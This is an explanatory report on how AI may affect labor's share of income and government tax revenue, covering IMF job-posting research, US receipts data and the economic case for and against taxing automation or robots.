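Some economists and think tanks consider this concern exaggerated. In *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) calculated that for revenue to drop below its starting level, the US labor share would have to fall from 57% to about 52% in a single year, and then keep falling to about 21% by the tenth year. The share stayed mostly between 57% and 64% from the 1950s to 2023. ITIF expects displaced workers to move into new occupations, as they did after earlier waves of automation.

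ITIF's method is strict in one respect, because it deducts the lost tax on wages without adding any tax on the profits that replace them. But its test for success is very easy to pass. The thresholds imply growth of about 4.5% a year, close to the US average before subtracting inflation. With growth of 2% a year after inflation, the same method gives a labor share threshold of about 39% in the tenth year, not 21%. If a government collected the same number of dollars each year through ten years of 4.5% growth, its revenue would fall from about 17% of GDP to 11%, while its costs would rise with prices and wages.

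Dynan and colleagues make the argument more carefully, using the long-term projections of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). The CBO assumes that AI will add only 0.1 percentage point a year to productivity growth over the coming decade, and it projects that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056. In the mildest of their four scenarios, AI adds another half a point a year, and workers and owners gain in proportion to what they already earn. Debt then ends up lower than the CBO projects by 39% of GDP.

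In the harshest scenario, AI adds one percentage point to annual growth, the unemployment rate rises by 2 points, and another 4% of adults leave the labor force. After thirty years, the economy is 35% larger than it would otherwise have been, and the richest fifth of Americans receive all of the extra income as owners of capital. Debt still ends up lower than projected by 49% of GDP. If the same people received part of the gains as wages, debt would be lower than projected by 94% of GDP, and smaller relative to the economy than it is today.

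The difference between 49% and 94% comes from the tax rate. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the government would collect only 15% of the new capital income, compared with the 25.9% the richest fifth pay on average. They assume that half of the new income comes from investments that barely pay for themselves, taxed at about 10%, and half from existing assets and unusually high profits, taxed at about 28%. The average is 19%, from which they subtract 4 points for tax evasion.

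Researchers at Yale University's Budget Lab found an effect of similar size over a shorter period. They estimate that rapid AI growth would bring in roughly half as much extra revenue by 2030 if more income went to capital, according to Business Report's *AI could boost the economy, but can it help fix America’s debt?*. If AI adds only a little to growth, they estimate almost no change in revenue by that year, Axios reported.

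AI could also help governments directly. Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget* lists possible savings from better detection of fraud and improper payments, and from better-targeted tax audits.

The American estimates are more favorable than the Windfall Trust's partly because, even in the harshest scenario of Dynan and colleagues, only the additional income goes to capital. They do not estimate the revenue lost when displaced workers' former pay becomes profit, and they do not include any new programs to support those workers. They also leave out flows of profit between countries. That omission matters less for the United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, than it would for a country that buys its AI from them.

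In the mildest scenario, higher tax revenue contributes only 2 of the 39 points of improvement that Dynan and colleagues calculate. Another 7 come from the combined effect of a larger economy and higher interest rates on existing debt. The remaining 30 come from federal spending that grows more slowly than the economy, partly because Social Security pensions rise only with prices once people have retired. Dynan and colleagues doubt that Congress would let spending lag so far behind for thirty years, and they warn that the improvement may prove "at least partly illusory". Apart from Social Security and the large health programs, federal spending has shown no lasting decline relative to GDP for decades.

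## Is AI already reducing labor income or tax receipts?

As of December 2026, AI appears to have slowed hiring in some of the jobs it can help with most, especially for young people. It has not visibly reduced total employment, and US tax data show no clear loss of revenue. Georgieva's statement in October that there was "no apparent impact on the job market" is therefore fair for total employment. But labor income also depends on how much workers earn, and the tax collected on it varies with how that income is distributed among them.

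The day after her post appeared, at the Bangkok panel that Kurtenbach covered, Georgieva described young people who would once have gone into routine professional jobs "now serving coffee in Starbucks". An American graduate who takes a $35,000 café job instead of a $70,000 office job still counts as employed, but pays half the payroll tax and well under half the income tax.

### What the IMF's exposure figures measure

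The figures Georgieva cites, about 40% of jobs worldwide and 60% in advanced economies, come from a paper that IMF staff published in January 2024. The staff scored each occupation by how well AI can perform the abilities it requires. They counted occupations that scored above the median as exposed, then added up the people who work in them. The percentages therefore depend partly on the choice of cutoff. They are higher in rich countries because more people there work in offices.

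A second score, for complementarity, separates jobs that AI is likely to assist from jobs it could take over. Judges and clerks both work with documents that AI can read and draft, but people will probably still want a human judge to decide the case, so AI is more likely to help the judge and replace the clerk. The staff put roughly half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies in the group that AI is likely to assist. About 40% of jobs in Singapore are highly complementary to AI but only 3% in Laos, according to the IMF's *How Artificial Intelligence Will Affect Asia's Economies* (2025).

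Neither score includes what AI costs, how many firms use it, or whether customers buy more of a service when it gets cheaper. A country with 60% of its jobs exposed could lose none of them, or it could lose many jobs that the staff classed as complementary.

### Hiring in Asia

The 10% fall in employer demand that Georgieva mentioned comes from the IMF's October 2026 regional report on Asia and the Pacific. IMF economists collected monthly data on about 40 million online job postings from 19 economies through April 2026. According to Lee (2026), *IMF 아시아 AI 일자리 보고서*, a Korean summary of the research, they compared occupations more and less exposed to AI within the same country, industry and month. For example, a slump in Thai banking would not distort the result if it reduced postings for all bank jobs equally. The economists also accounted for how easily people can do each job from home.

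Postings for the two groups moved almost together until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A gap opened in 2024 and 2025 and reached nearly 10%. IMF economist Divya Kirti gave programming as an example of the first group and managing supplier relations as an example of the second, according to Yam News' *IMF談亞洲徵才* (2026).

The 10% is a relative figure, so employers may have posted fewer exposed jobs or more non-exposed ones. It also applies to new openings, not to existing jobs. Suppose a company has 100 employees in an exposed occupation and normally hires 15 a year to replace those who leave. If it hires 10% fewer, it ends the year with 98.5 employees on average, and its payroll has begun to shrink without layoffs.

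Lee reports that the gap appeared at about the time AI could complete tasks that take a person an hour, and that it did not widen when AI could handle a day's work. IMF economists point to new demand for people who can write prompts, connect AI models to company documents and build AI agents. About 6% of firms ask for AI skills in their job postings, and these firms' hiring has grown faster than other firms', even in highly exposed occupations, as webindia123's *AI reshapes labour demand across Asia, posing challenges for job creation* (2026) also describes. This does not prove that AI creates jobs, because growing companies may be more likely to adopt it.

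So far the fall in demand has outweighed the new opportunities, and workers have not moved away from exposed occupations. Only about 5% of workers change occupation in a year.

Online postings also miss much of Asia's labor market, including informal work, small businesses and jobs found through friends. Interest rates were high and growth was slowing when the gap appeared, so Lee doubts that AI caused all of it. Comparing jobs within an industry removes part of that problem, but a firm short of money may still cut programmer hiring before sales hiring for reasons unrelated to AI.

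### Young workers and total employment

A hiring slowdown affects people looking for their first job first. The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), in which the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to follow workers by age and occupation. After late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to the least exposed ones, after adjusting for changes that affected a whole firm. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Pay hardly changed, so employers adjusted by hiring fewer people rather than by paying them less.

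In South Korea, the number of jobs held by people aged 15 to 29 fell by 211,000 between July 2022 and July 2025, and 98.6% of that loss was in industries highly exposed to AI. Jobs held by people in their fifties rose by 209,000. Lee takes these figures from the Bank of Korea and notes that Korean experts dispute both the measurement and the cause. The country also has fewer young people each year, and the count begins four months before ChatGPT was released.

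Other researchers have found almost no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time, but the average effect on their earnings or hours was close to zero, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 1%. In October 2025, Yale's Budget Lab found that the mix of occupations in the US had changed only slightly faster than in the early years of the internet, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT.

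These results can all be true, because a serious loss for one group of graduates would hardly show up in national statistics. Suppose that young people in highly exposed occupations make up 2% of American employees. If 13% of their jobs disappeared, total employment would fall by less than 0.3%, and total pay would fall by even less, since young people earn less than average. The Danish data also end in 2024, when AI was much weaker than it is now. The Asian postings are better evidence on recent models, and they show a lasting drop in demand that is not accelerating.

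US employment figures for November 2026 are weak, but they don't clearly show that AI is the cause. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, while analysts had expected them to add about 90,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Unemployment still fell to 4.0% because about 178,000 people left the labor force. CBS News linked the slowdown to interest rates and inflation in *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

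Immigration also affects how many new jobs the economy needs. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua, for *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), that job growth had averaged 47,000 a month over three months, which was enough to keep unemployment from rising because net immigration was near zero. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics went further, telling clients that the economy was at or near full employment, with few people left to hire. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union said companies were neither hiring nor firing. That could be an early effect of AI, but it could also mean that employers are nervous about the economy.

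The American labor force shrank by 1 million in a year. People who leave the labor force don't count as unemployed, but they stop paying payroll tax, whatever their reason for leaving.

### Wages and the labor share

American hourly wages rose by 3% in the year to November, while prices rose by 3.7%. Employers added an average of 71,000 jobs a month in 2026, which would increase employment by about 0.5% over a full year. If hours per worker stayed the same, total pay grew by about 3.5%, slightly less than prices.

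The labor share falls when productivity grows faster than inflation-adjusted hourly pay. Andrew Husby, an economist at the bank BNP Paribas, expects productivity to make up for slow job growth. If output per hour rises by 2% while hourly pay loses 0.7% of its purchasing power, the labor share shrinks by about 2.7%, for example from 57% to 55.5%. This is approximate because hourly wages leave out health insurance, bonuses and company stock, and because consumer prices can rise faster than the prices companies receive.

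The US Bureau of Labor Statistics initially estimated labor's share of output in nonfarm businesses at 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. This figure covers only part of the economy, so its level is not comparable with labor's share of national income.

Most of the fall in labor's share of income happened too early for AI to have caused it. The American share has been declining since about 2000. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2024 that the global share had fallen by 0.6 percentage points between 2019 and 2022 and then stayed flat, so nearly all of that decline came before ChatGPT was released.

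In April 2026 the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, saw no gain from AI yet in national productivity figures, although he thought entry-level hiring might be softening, according to IANS's *AI boom yet to lift global productivity* (2026). If AI is not yet measurably raising output per worker, it is unlikely to have replaced many workers. It may still have lowered labor's share of income, because companies that sell chips and computing power have made very large profits from the investment boom, and those profits raise capital's share even if nobody loses a job.

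### Tax receipts

The United States publishes detailed data on receipts every month, so it is a good place to look for early effects. The most useful figure is withheld tax, the income and payroll tax that employers deduct from paychecks. The table compares the start of fiscal 2026 with the same months a year earlier. The figures come from the Congressional Budget Office's April review and, for the shorter period, its *Monthly Budget Review for January 2026* (2026).

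| Change in US federal receipts, % | October–January | October–April |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld income and payroll taxes | +4 | +3 |
| Other income and payroll taxes, minus refunds | +42 | +11 |
| Payroll taxes, withheld or not | +4 | +5 |
| Corporate income tax | −16 | −23 |
| Customs duties | +321 | +220 |
| All receipts | +12 | +7 |

Withheld taxes grew by 3.4%, more slowly than the economy. Lawder (2026), in *US starts 2027 fiscal year with record October budget deficit*, reports that the federal deficit was an estimated 6.2% of GDP in fiscal 2026, up from 5.8% the year before. Together with the deficits in dollars, those percentages imply that GDP grew by roughly 5% before adjusting for inflation.

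Either AI eroding the labor tax base or a tax cut could make taxes on pay lag in this way, and Congress had just passed a tax cut. The July 2025 law that gave companies larger deductions also let workers deduct some tips and overtime pay from their taxable income. Payroll tax, which those deductions do not reduce, grew by about 5%, in line with the economy.

Payroll tax receipts grew by $53 billion in the first seven months of fiscal 2026, which is reassuring, but that figure is provisional. Employers send income and payroll taxes in one payment, which the Treasury divides using advance estimates and corrects when it has more information, such as tax returns. In 2024 it moved $34 billion of past receipts from income tax to payroll tax, according to the Congressional Budget Office. A correction of similar size could substantially change the 2026 growth figure.

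The Fiscal Times reported in *Deficit Hits $2 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) that growth in total receipts had slowed to 3% after eleven months. Tariffs explain much of the slowdown. The government collected far more in customs duties early in the year but later had to refund tariffs, and Reuters named the refunds as one cause of the larger deficit. The year's record receipts are therefore poor evidence of whether AI is raising or lowering tax revenue.

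### Has the AI boom raised revenue?

Georgieva says the boom is lifting short-term growth, especially in the United States and the Asian countries that supply the hardware. Governments collect some of that growth as tax on pay. American manufacturers added 13,000 jobs in November, which Rainey attributes partly to AI investment. Construction companies added 8,000.

Corporate tax receipts fell by $86 billion in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). Income and payroll tax receipts rose by $169 billion over the same period, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, so the fall in corporate tax offset about half of that increase.

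The investment boom probably contributed to the fall. Companies that deduct the full price of new servers at once can't deduct anything more for them later, so the government eventually recovers much of the tax if the servers earn a profit. But if companies keep increasing their spending, new deductions keep postponing the tax. Nobody can tell from the monthly totals how much of the $86 billion came from data centers.

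Capital gains are harder to track because the Treasury does not report the tax on them separately each month. People who sell shares at a profit usually pay the tax themselves, in quarterly installments or with their annual return. Such payments also include tax on business income. They rose by $105 billion, or 11%, in fiscal 2025, which would fit a rising stock market.

The 42% jump in early fiscal 2026 is weaker evidence. Californians affected by the wildfires of early 2025 had been allowed to pay late, and much of their money arrived in October 2025. From February to April, which includes the main filing season, receipts other than withheld taxes were about 7% lower than a year earlier. These receipts are net of refunds, which the new deductions probably increased. In October 2026 payments of this kind fell by 36%, mainly because the late Californian payments had raised the previous year's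 figure. The stock boom may well have brought in extra tax, but changes in deadlines and refunds make it hard to tell how much.

Any such gain could also reverse quickly. Gourinchas warned in April of a large fall in the value of AI companies. Such a fall would reduce capital gains tax receipts even if every worker kept their job, and a finance ministry could mistake the effect of a market crash for a lasting loss of its tax base.

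### How erosion would first show up

The first warning signs would probably appear in job postings, then in employment of people in their early twenties. Both change before companies dismiss established staff, though neither measures tax revenue. If the gap in Asian job postings widened again or spread to experienced workers, the risk to revenue would be more immediate.

Withheld taxes would show the effect next, because the government receives them within days of each payday. The change would be small at first. If the labor share fell from 60% to 59% in a year while the economy grew by 5% before adjusting for inflation, total pay would still grow by about 3.3%. American withheld taxes grew at almost exactly that rate in early fiscal 2026, when a tax cut was in effect. A convincing signal would therefore have to last several years, and analysts would have to subtract the effect of new tax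 laws. Once the Treasury has corrected its estimates, payroll tax is the better test, because payroll tax rates rarely change.

Profits would help distinguish the effects of AI from an ordinary recession, in which pay and profits usually weaken together. If AI were replacing workers, output and profits would keep growing while revenue from taxes on pay fell behind. Revenue from taxes on capital should then rise and make up part of the loss. If it did not, the profits would be going abroad, escaping tax through deductions, or reaching customers as lower prices. Economists could confirm the shift from labor's share of income only later, because statisticians revise that figure for years as they receive better data on profits and the self-employed.

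A recession could also bring on the change suddenly. Lee describes a scenario from the IMF's regional report in which AI spreads quickly but most of its effect on jobs appears in the next downturn, when companies decide which workers they can do without. Tax revenue would fall in that recession with or without AI, so AI's effect on revenue would show up in the recovery, if output returned to its earlier path but taxes on pay did not.

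## Why does the IMF advise against a general robot tax?

The April 2026 note rejects blunt robot taxes, even though taxing the machines that replace workers looks like an obvious remedy if taxes on pay fall behind output. The note doesn't explain why, but an earlier paper by IMF staff did give reasons. *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI* (Brollo, Dabla-Norris and colleagues, 2024) advised against special taxes on AI because they would be hard to put into practice and could hold back productivity. Both papers give their authors' views, not the IMF's.

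Brollo and colleagues concede that such a tax could do some good in theory. Era Dabla-Norris, who led the work with Ruud de Mooij, presented the work in January 2025 at an event of the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office. The slide about taxing AI in *AI and Role of Fiscal Policies* (Dabla-Norris, 2025) lists two reasons to tax automation when workers find it costly to change jobs, and one objection, that AI taxes are difficult to implement.

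### How a tax on machines can waste resources

Suppose a worker costs a firm $100 a year and a machine can do the same work for $90. Without a tax, the firm buys the machine, the worker moves to another job worth $100, and the economy gains $10. A 20% tax on the machine raises its cost to $108, so the firm keeps the worker. The economy misses the $10 gain, and the government collects nothing because the firm doesn't buy the machine.

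The result depends on how much the machine saves. In each row below, the worker costs $100 and the tax is 20%.

| Machine's cost before tax | Cost with tax | Firm chooses | Tax collected | Output wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $72 | machine | $12 | none |
| $80 | $96 | machine | $16 | none |
| $90 | $108 | worker | none | $10 |
| $98 | $117.60 | worker | none | $2 |

The tax raises money only from machines that firms still buy despite it. It stops them from buying machines that cost between about $83 and $100, so it wastes at most about $17 per worker. A supporter could fairly reply that the tax blocks only the least useful automation. That reply is weaker for a high tax, since a 100% rate would block every machine that costs more than $50.

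Economists call production efficient when rearranging workers and machines could not produce more from the same resources. The 20% tax makes production inefficient, because the economy could have produced $10 more. Brollo and colleagues begin their case against taxing AI with a 1971 theorem about production efficiency by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees.

In principle, a government could avoid all distortion by charging each person a fixed sum that doesn't depend on what they earn or buy. In practice, it has to tax income and spending, which discourages some work and some purchases. Diamond and Mirrlees proved that, under certain conditions, the best tax system still doesn't distort firms' choice between workers and machines, however much the government wants to redistribute.

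Households care about the prices they pay and the wages they take home. A government that can tax everything households buy and sell can hold both steady while firms reorganize production. Suppose firms buy the $90 machine and clerks' pre-tax wages fall as a result. The government cuts the tax on clerks' pay until they take home as much as before. The economy still produces $10 more, which the government can use to lower the tax on something everyone buys, such as bread. Everyone is better off, so the tax system that blocked the machine can't have been the best one.

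The proof assumes the government can set a separate tax rate on every good and every kind of work. Real income taxes don't do this, because a clerk and an engineer with the same pay owe the same tax. The proof also assumes that firms earn no economic rent, or that the government taxes all of it away. Markets must be competitive, with no monopoly, and prices must reflect true costs, with no untaxed pollution. Anyone willing to work at the going wage must be able to find a job. None of these conditions holds fully, and economists have built models in which their failure justifies a tax on automation.

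The theorem still strongly influences tax design. It is a standard argument for letting firms subtract the VAT on their purchases, as the baker does with a new oven. When governments limit that right, the tax raises costs along the whole supply chain. The IMF estimated in its October 2026 *Fiscal Monitor* that fixing such flaws would bring well-being gains worth 0.26% of GDP on average and up to 0.8% (reported in Lawder, 2026, *IMF research shows better tax system design can raise revenue*). A robot tax has the same flaw, because a parts maker that pays it will try to pass the cost on to the carmaker, and the carmaker to its customers.

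Production efficiency is compatible with taxing capital. Brollo and colleagues repeat the usual conclusion that a tax on capital income should place the same effective rate on an extra investment of any kind. For example, a shareholder pays the same tax on dividends whether the company bought robots or office buildings. A robot tax would put robots at a disadvantage by taxing them more heavily than other investments.

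### If displaced workers stay unemployed

The $10 annual gain in the example depends on the worker finding another job worth $100 a year. Suppose the machine lasts five years and the worker is unemployed for the first six months. The machine saves $50 over its life, but the economy loses $50 of the worker's output, which cancels the gain. If the search takes longer, the economy would have been better off without the machine, ignoring any value the worker places on free time. A machine costing $60 a year saves $200 over five years, so it would take two years of unemployment to cancel that gain.

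Brollo and colleagues studied this problem in a model of a typical advanced economy with 7% unemployment. The economy has two sectors that start out identical. In one, machines that can replace workers become four times as productive by 2030, and employment falls by 20% over about 15 years. Wages end up about 15% higher because automation raises productivity and the other sector needs more workers. But unemployment rises first. Displaced workers may lack the skills the other sector needs, and firms there have to pay to retrain them. Unemployed people live only on their benefits, which start at half their former wage.

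In the simulation, the government funds unemployment benefits during the transition with a temporary tax on either labor-replacing machines or wages. The machine tax leads to less unemployment but lower average wages over 15 years. If workers can change sectors at modest cost, people are likely to be worse off overall with the machine tax. At the highest cost the staff tried, people are better off with it, even if the government attaches no value to redistribution. The staff conclude that the case for taxing AI is stronger if the disruption is faster and deeper than in past waves of automation.

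This is a notable concession, but the simulation compares the machine tax with a tax on wages, while the staff's preferred remedy is to tax capital income in general. The simulation may also exaggerate job losses. The 20% figure is based on a McKinsey projection that machines could take over 20% to 30% of working time by 2030. Part of that is time saved in jobs that survive, but the model treats all of it as lost jobs.

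In another respect, the model is too optimistic for the futures that the April note describes, because workers in the model can move to an unautomated sector. In the note's scenarios, AI could do most kinds of work, so such a sector might not exist. By the staff's 2024 reasoning, the case for a temporary tax would be strongest in the runaway scenario. Yet Barhoumi and colleagues advise against blunt robot taxes in both scenarios and do not explain why their advice differs from that reasoning. The practical objections are the most likely reason.

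### What slower adoption would cost

Slowing automation lowers wages in the simulation. Speakers at the Bangkok session on taxation also discussed this trade-off. According to Bangkokbiznews, a tax that slows the replacement of workers might reduce job losses but would delay gains in productivity and wages.

Georgieva estimates that AI could add half a percentage point a year to global growth. A robot tax that delayed all of that growth for two years would leave the global economy about 1% smaller than it would be without the tax. An actual tax would reduce output by less, because firms would still buy the machines that save the most.

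The *Fiscal Monitor* gives some evidence that taxing investment reduces it. As Lawder reports, typical corporate income taxes raise the cost of capital by 15% to 20%. If governments let firms deduct investments immediately and still taxed economic rents, the long-term stock of capital could grow by 6.4% in advanced economies and 8.2% in low-income ones, and output by 2.1% to 2.7%. Because these estimates cover all kinds of investment, they suggest that a robot tax would reduce output but don't show by how much.

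A robot tax would also work against other policies in the April note. Barhoumi and colleagues want governments to help small firms that are short of money adopt AI, for example by giving them access to shared computing infrastructure. A government that also taxed AI would raise the cost of the technology it was helping these firms adopt.

However, a percentage tax may do little to slow a technology that is quickly getting cheaper. The April note reports that the price of using some leading AI models has fallen by more than 99%. If the $90 machine costs $45 a year later, the 20% tax raises its cost to $54 and the firm buys it. The tax then delays the purchase by at most a year, which limits both the harm to productivity and the protection for the worker.

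Falling prices also reduce the revenue from the tax. If an AI service does the $100 job for $1, a 20% tax on the service brings in 20 cents. A worker taxed at 35% would have paid $35. To replace that money, the government would have to base the tax on the lost wage, as Bill Gates suggested.

### Deciding what to tax

The staff's main practical objection is that officials would have to identify which technologies displace workers. Tax codes usually sort equipment by features such as how long it lasts, but a computer's expected life is a poor guide to whether it will help an accountant or replace one.

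Economic research gives only a rough guide to which technologies replace workers. Brollo and colleagues cite studies finding that machinery and equipment tend to make workers more productive, while computer hardware helps highly skilled workers and replaces less skilled ones. Software generally replaces labor. By one estimate, when software becomes 1% cheaper relative to workers, firms use about 1.7% more software per worker. A general tax on machinery could therefore tax many machines that help workers and leave untaxed the software that replaces them.

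Generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, is especially hard to classify. A firm that adopts it may buy software and computing hardware, hire AI researchers and train its existing staff. The same product can also affect jobs differently from one firm to another. Suppose two law firms subscribe to the same AI service for drafting contracts. One dismisses two paralegals, and the other keeps its paralegals and takes on more clients. A tax on the subscription would cost both firms the same. To tax only the first firm, the tax office would have to establish why the paralegals lost their jobs.

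Companies would also have a reason to relabel what they buy. If the law taxed robots but not conveyor systems, for example, manufacturers would start selling robots as "robotic conveyor systems". The larger the difference in tax, the more they would gain.

However, governments already make difficult distinctions, such as which projects count as research for a tax credit and which workers count as employees. In 1991 a British tribunal ruled that Jaffa Cakes were cakes, which are free of VAT, rather than chocolate-covered biscuits, which are taxed. The international tax data that the IMF staff used already separate purchased software, computer hardware and buildings, so a government could tax purchased software at a special rate without inventing a category.

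The staff's own proposals depend on similar distinctions. The staff want governments to reconsider deductions that are more generous for labor-displacing software than for other assets, and they admit that this could do harm if the category is broad enough to include software that helps workers. Still, withdrawing a tax break is easier to defend than adding a tax. If the government ends up taxing software and buildings equally, firms gain nothing by relabeling one as the other, whereas a robot tax creates a new difference in tax treatment for them to exploit.

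The difficulty of defining what to tax is therefore a strong argument against a high tax based on each machine's effect on jobs, but a weaker one against a low tax on an existing category, because mistakes would cost less and firms would gain less by avoiding it.

### Firms and software can move

Brollo and colleagues also warn that companies could easily avoid a tax on AI by moving the AI abroad or producing it there. A bank can run its customer service software on servers abroad without its customers noticing. Factory robots are harder to move, but a manufacturer can build its next factory in another country.

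In a chapter of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), researchers found that multinational companies move profits and investment across borders to reduce their taxes. These companies produce more than 20% of the world's output, according to Anadolu Agency's *IMF warns debt-financed tax cuts increase global interest rates*. The chapter is about corporate income tax, so it offers only indirect evidence of how firms would respond to a robot tax.

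A government could tax the user of the AI instead of its owner. Many countries already charge VAT on digital services from abroad, based on where the customer is. A hospital or hotel can't leave the country to avoid a charge on its software. But firms normally get back the VAT on what they buy. The charge would therefore affect their choice between workers and AI only if the government refused to refund it, which would make it the kind of tax on production that the *Fiscal Monitor* criticizes.

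Taxing the user would also hurt firms that compete internationally. A translation agency that pays the tax could lose clients to a foreign agency that doesn't, and the government would then lose revenue from the agency's other taxes. The mobility argument is therefore strongest for services that customers can buy from anywhere, and much weaker for hospitals, hotels and local shops.

### Other ways to help displaced workers

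The staff think a government would have better ways to help workers even if it could define and enforce a robot tax. When the paper came out, Dabla-Norris told reporters that countries could strengthen existing taxes instead of adding new ones that might do more harm than good if badly designed (Fitzgerald, *Countries need to take 'agile approach' in age of AI, IMF says*). The paper also cites research by Klaus Prettner and Holger Strulik, who found that robot taxes reduce growth more than other ways of redistributing income.

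The staff's evidence on benefits comes from American local labor markets between 2000 and 2007, when manufacturers were installing industrial robots. Robots reduced wages in these areas, but by about two thirds less in states with more generous unemployment insurance. Brollo and colleagues suggest that more generous benefits gave people time to find work that suited their skills. They made no difference to the number of jobs lost.

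They also found that one more robot per thousand workers raised the poverty rate by 0.3 percentage points. Most of that increase disappeared in areas with more generous cash assistance for poor families. The staff accounted for differences in population, manufacturing and competition from Chinese imports, but states with more generous assistance may differ from others in ways the staff did not measure. Robots in that period mostly replaced manual and routine work, so office workers displaced by AI might fare differently.

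In the staff's model, permanently higher unemployment benefits discourage people from looking for work. Benefits that rise temporarily with unemployment work better, and unemployment rises less if the government also pays for retraining. This approach lets firms buy money-saving machines while the government supports the people who lose their jobs.

The approach works best when the machine saves a lot. The owner of the $60 machine gains $200 over five years, so a government could tax part of the gain and fully replace the $50 the worker loses in six months without a job. The owner of the $90 machine gains only $50 over the same period, so the government would have to take all of it to compensate the same worker, and even that would not be enough if the worker took longer to find a job.

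Help also has to reach the people who need it, but only about half of unemployed workers in advanced economies receive unemployment benefits, and very few do in most developing countries. Even in rich countries, payments usually stop within a year. A government that can't extend its benefits or tax capital income more heavily has less reason to follow the IMF staff's advice, though it would probably struggle to run a robot tax too.

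### What "blunt" leaves open

The staff's wording was stricter in 2024 than in 2026. In 2024, Brollo and colleagues advised against any special tax on generative AI, which would include a narrow one, while in 2026 Barhoumi and colleagues advised only against "blunt" robot taxes. The April note doesn't show whether the staff had become more open to narrow taxes or just chose a shorter phrase.

A narrow tax might apply to purchased software, where the evidence that it replaces workers is strongest. But a law firm that bought the software and kept its paralegals would pay as much tax as one that bought it and dismissed them.

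The 2024 paper also discusses a charge on layoffs. A firm that dismisses workers leaves the government to pay their benefits, so it has too little reason to keep them. A layoff charge would correct this without requiring the government to define a robot, because the firm would owe it whatever the reason for the dismissal. American states already do something similar by charging employers more for unemployment insurance if their former workers have claimed more benefits. But firms that expect to pay for layoffs may hire fewer people, and the paper cites research suggesting that such charges can also reduce productivity.

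A temporary tax has the most support in the staff's own work, since it is what they simulated, but it would be difficult to time. If firms knew the tax would end in three years, many would wait and then buy their machines at once, so workers could lose their jobs suddenly instead of gradually. The government could lower the rate in steps to spread out the purchases. The government would also need the law and its definitions ready before the disruption began, when it could not yet know how many workers would struggle to find new jobs.

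## When does economic theory favor taxing automation?

The IMF staff's simulation is one of several models in which a temporary tax on automation makes people better off. In most of the others, the tax is roughly 1% to 7% of the price of the machines, and it fades as robots get cheaper or as displaced workers retire or find other jobs. These models favor a tax because they drop a condition of the Diamond–Mirrlees theorem, which implies that governments should not interfere with firms' choice between workers and machines. Results vary much more among models built specifically for AI, from an initial subsidy for AI in one to a tax that could double the cost of using it in another.

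### How a small tax on machines can help workers

Economists most often drop the condition that the government can set a different tax rate for each kind of work. In practice, tax offices know what people earn, but not how much effort it took or how easily a machine could replace them. If the government tops up small incomes generously, some high earners will work less to qualify, which limits how much the government can help low earners. Hisahiro Naito showed in 1999 that a government in this position can gain by letting production become slightly inefficient.

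*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) applies this idea to robots. Suppose a robot can do a clerk's job for $40,000 a year. Firms won't pay a clerk more than that, and competition between firms keeps them from paying less, so the clerk earns $40,000. Robots make engineers more productive, and an engineer earns $80,000. If the government taxes robots at 5%, a robot costs $42,000 a year, and the clerk's pay rises to $42,000 too. Firms then use fewer robots, so engineers become less productive and earn less.

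The table applies the paper's simplest model to one clerk and one engineer whose hours don't change. It assumes that 48% of output goes to people like the engineer, the share the paper uses for the United States.

| Robot tax | Clerk's pay | Engineer's pay | Tax collected | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40,000 | $80,000 | none | none |
| 1% | $40,400 | $79,142 | $449 | $9 |
| 5% | $42,000 | $75,881 | $1,915 | $204 |
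| 10% | $44,000 | $72,152 | $3,106 | $742 |

A 1% tax raises the clerk's pay by $400 and wastes $9. A 10% tax raises the clerk's pay ten times as much but wastes about eighty times as much. A small tax wastes little because the first robots that firms give up were barely profitable.

The robot tax also makes it easier to redistribute through the income tax. Without it, an engineer could earn a clerk's pay by working half the hours, so a generous supplement for people who earn $40,000 would tempt engineers to cut back. With the 5% robot tax, the engineer has to work 55% of the hours to earn a clerk's $42,000, so the government can give clerks a larger supplement before engineers start to cut back.

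This works only while clerks still have jobs. Once robots do all of the clerks' work, a higher price for robots raises nobody's pay, and the best robot tax is zero.

### A tax for one generation

To find out how long such a tax should last, Rebelo and colleagues built a larger model in which people choose between routine and non-routine work before their first job and can never switch, so an 18-year-old can still train as an engineer but a 50-year-old clerk is stuck. The government wants to help the older clerks without making clerical work attractive to the young. While the older clerks are still working, a robot tax helps by raising their pay. Once they retire, every remaining clerk will have chosen the job knowing that robots were coming. The best policy is then to redistribute little, so that most young people train for other work, and the robot tax is no longer useful.

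The best rate depends on how fast robots get cheaper and when the tax begins.

| Scenario | First decade | Second decade | Third decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax starts in 2018, robots get cheaper at the past pace | 5.1% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Tax starts in 2018, robots get cheaper as fast as computers did | 5.7% | 0.2% | none |
| Tax starts in 1988, when the model's automation begins | 9.1% | 2.9% | 0.7% |

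After the third decade, the tax is zero in every scenario. It falls almost to zero within ten years if robots get cheaper as fast as computers did, partly because discouraging the use of such cheap robots would waste more output. The remaining routine workers also work fewer hours in that scenario, so raising their pay does less good.

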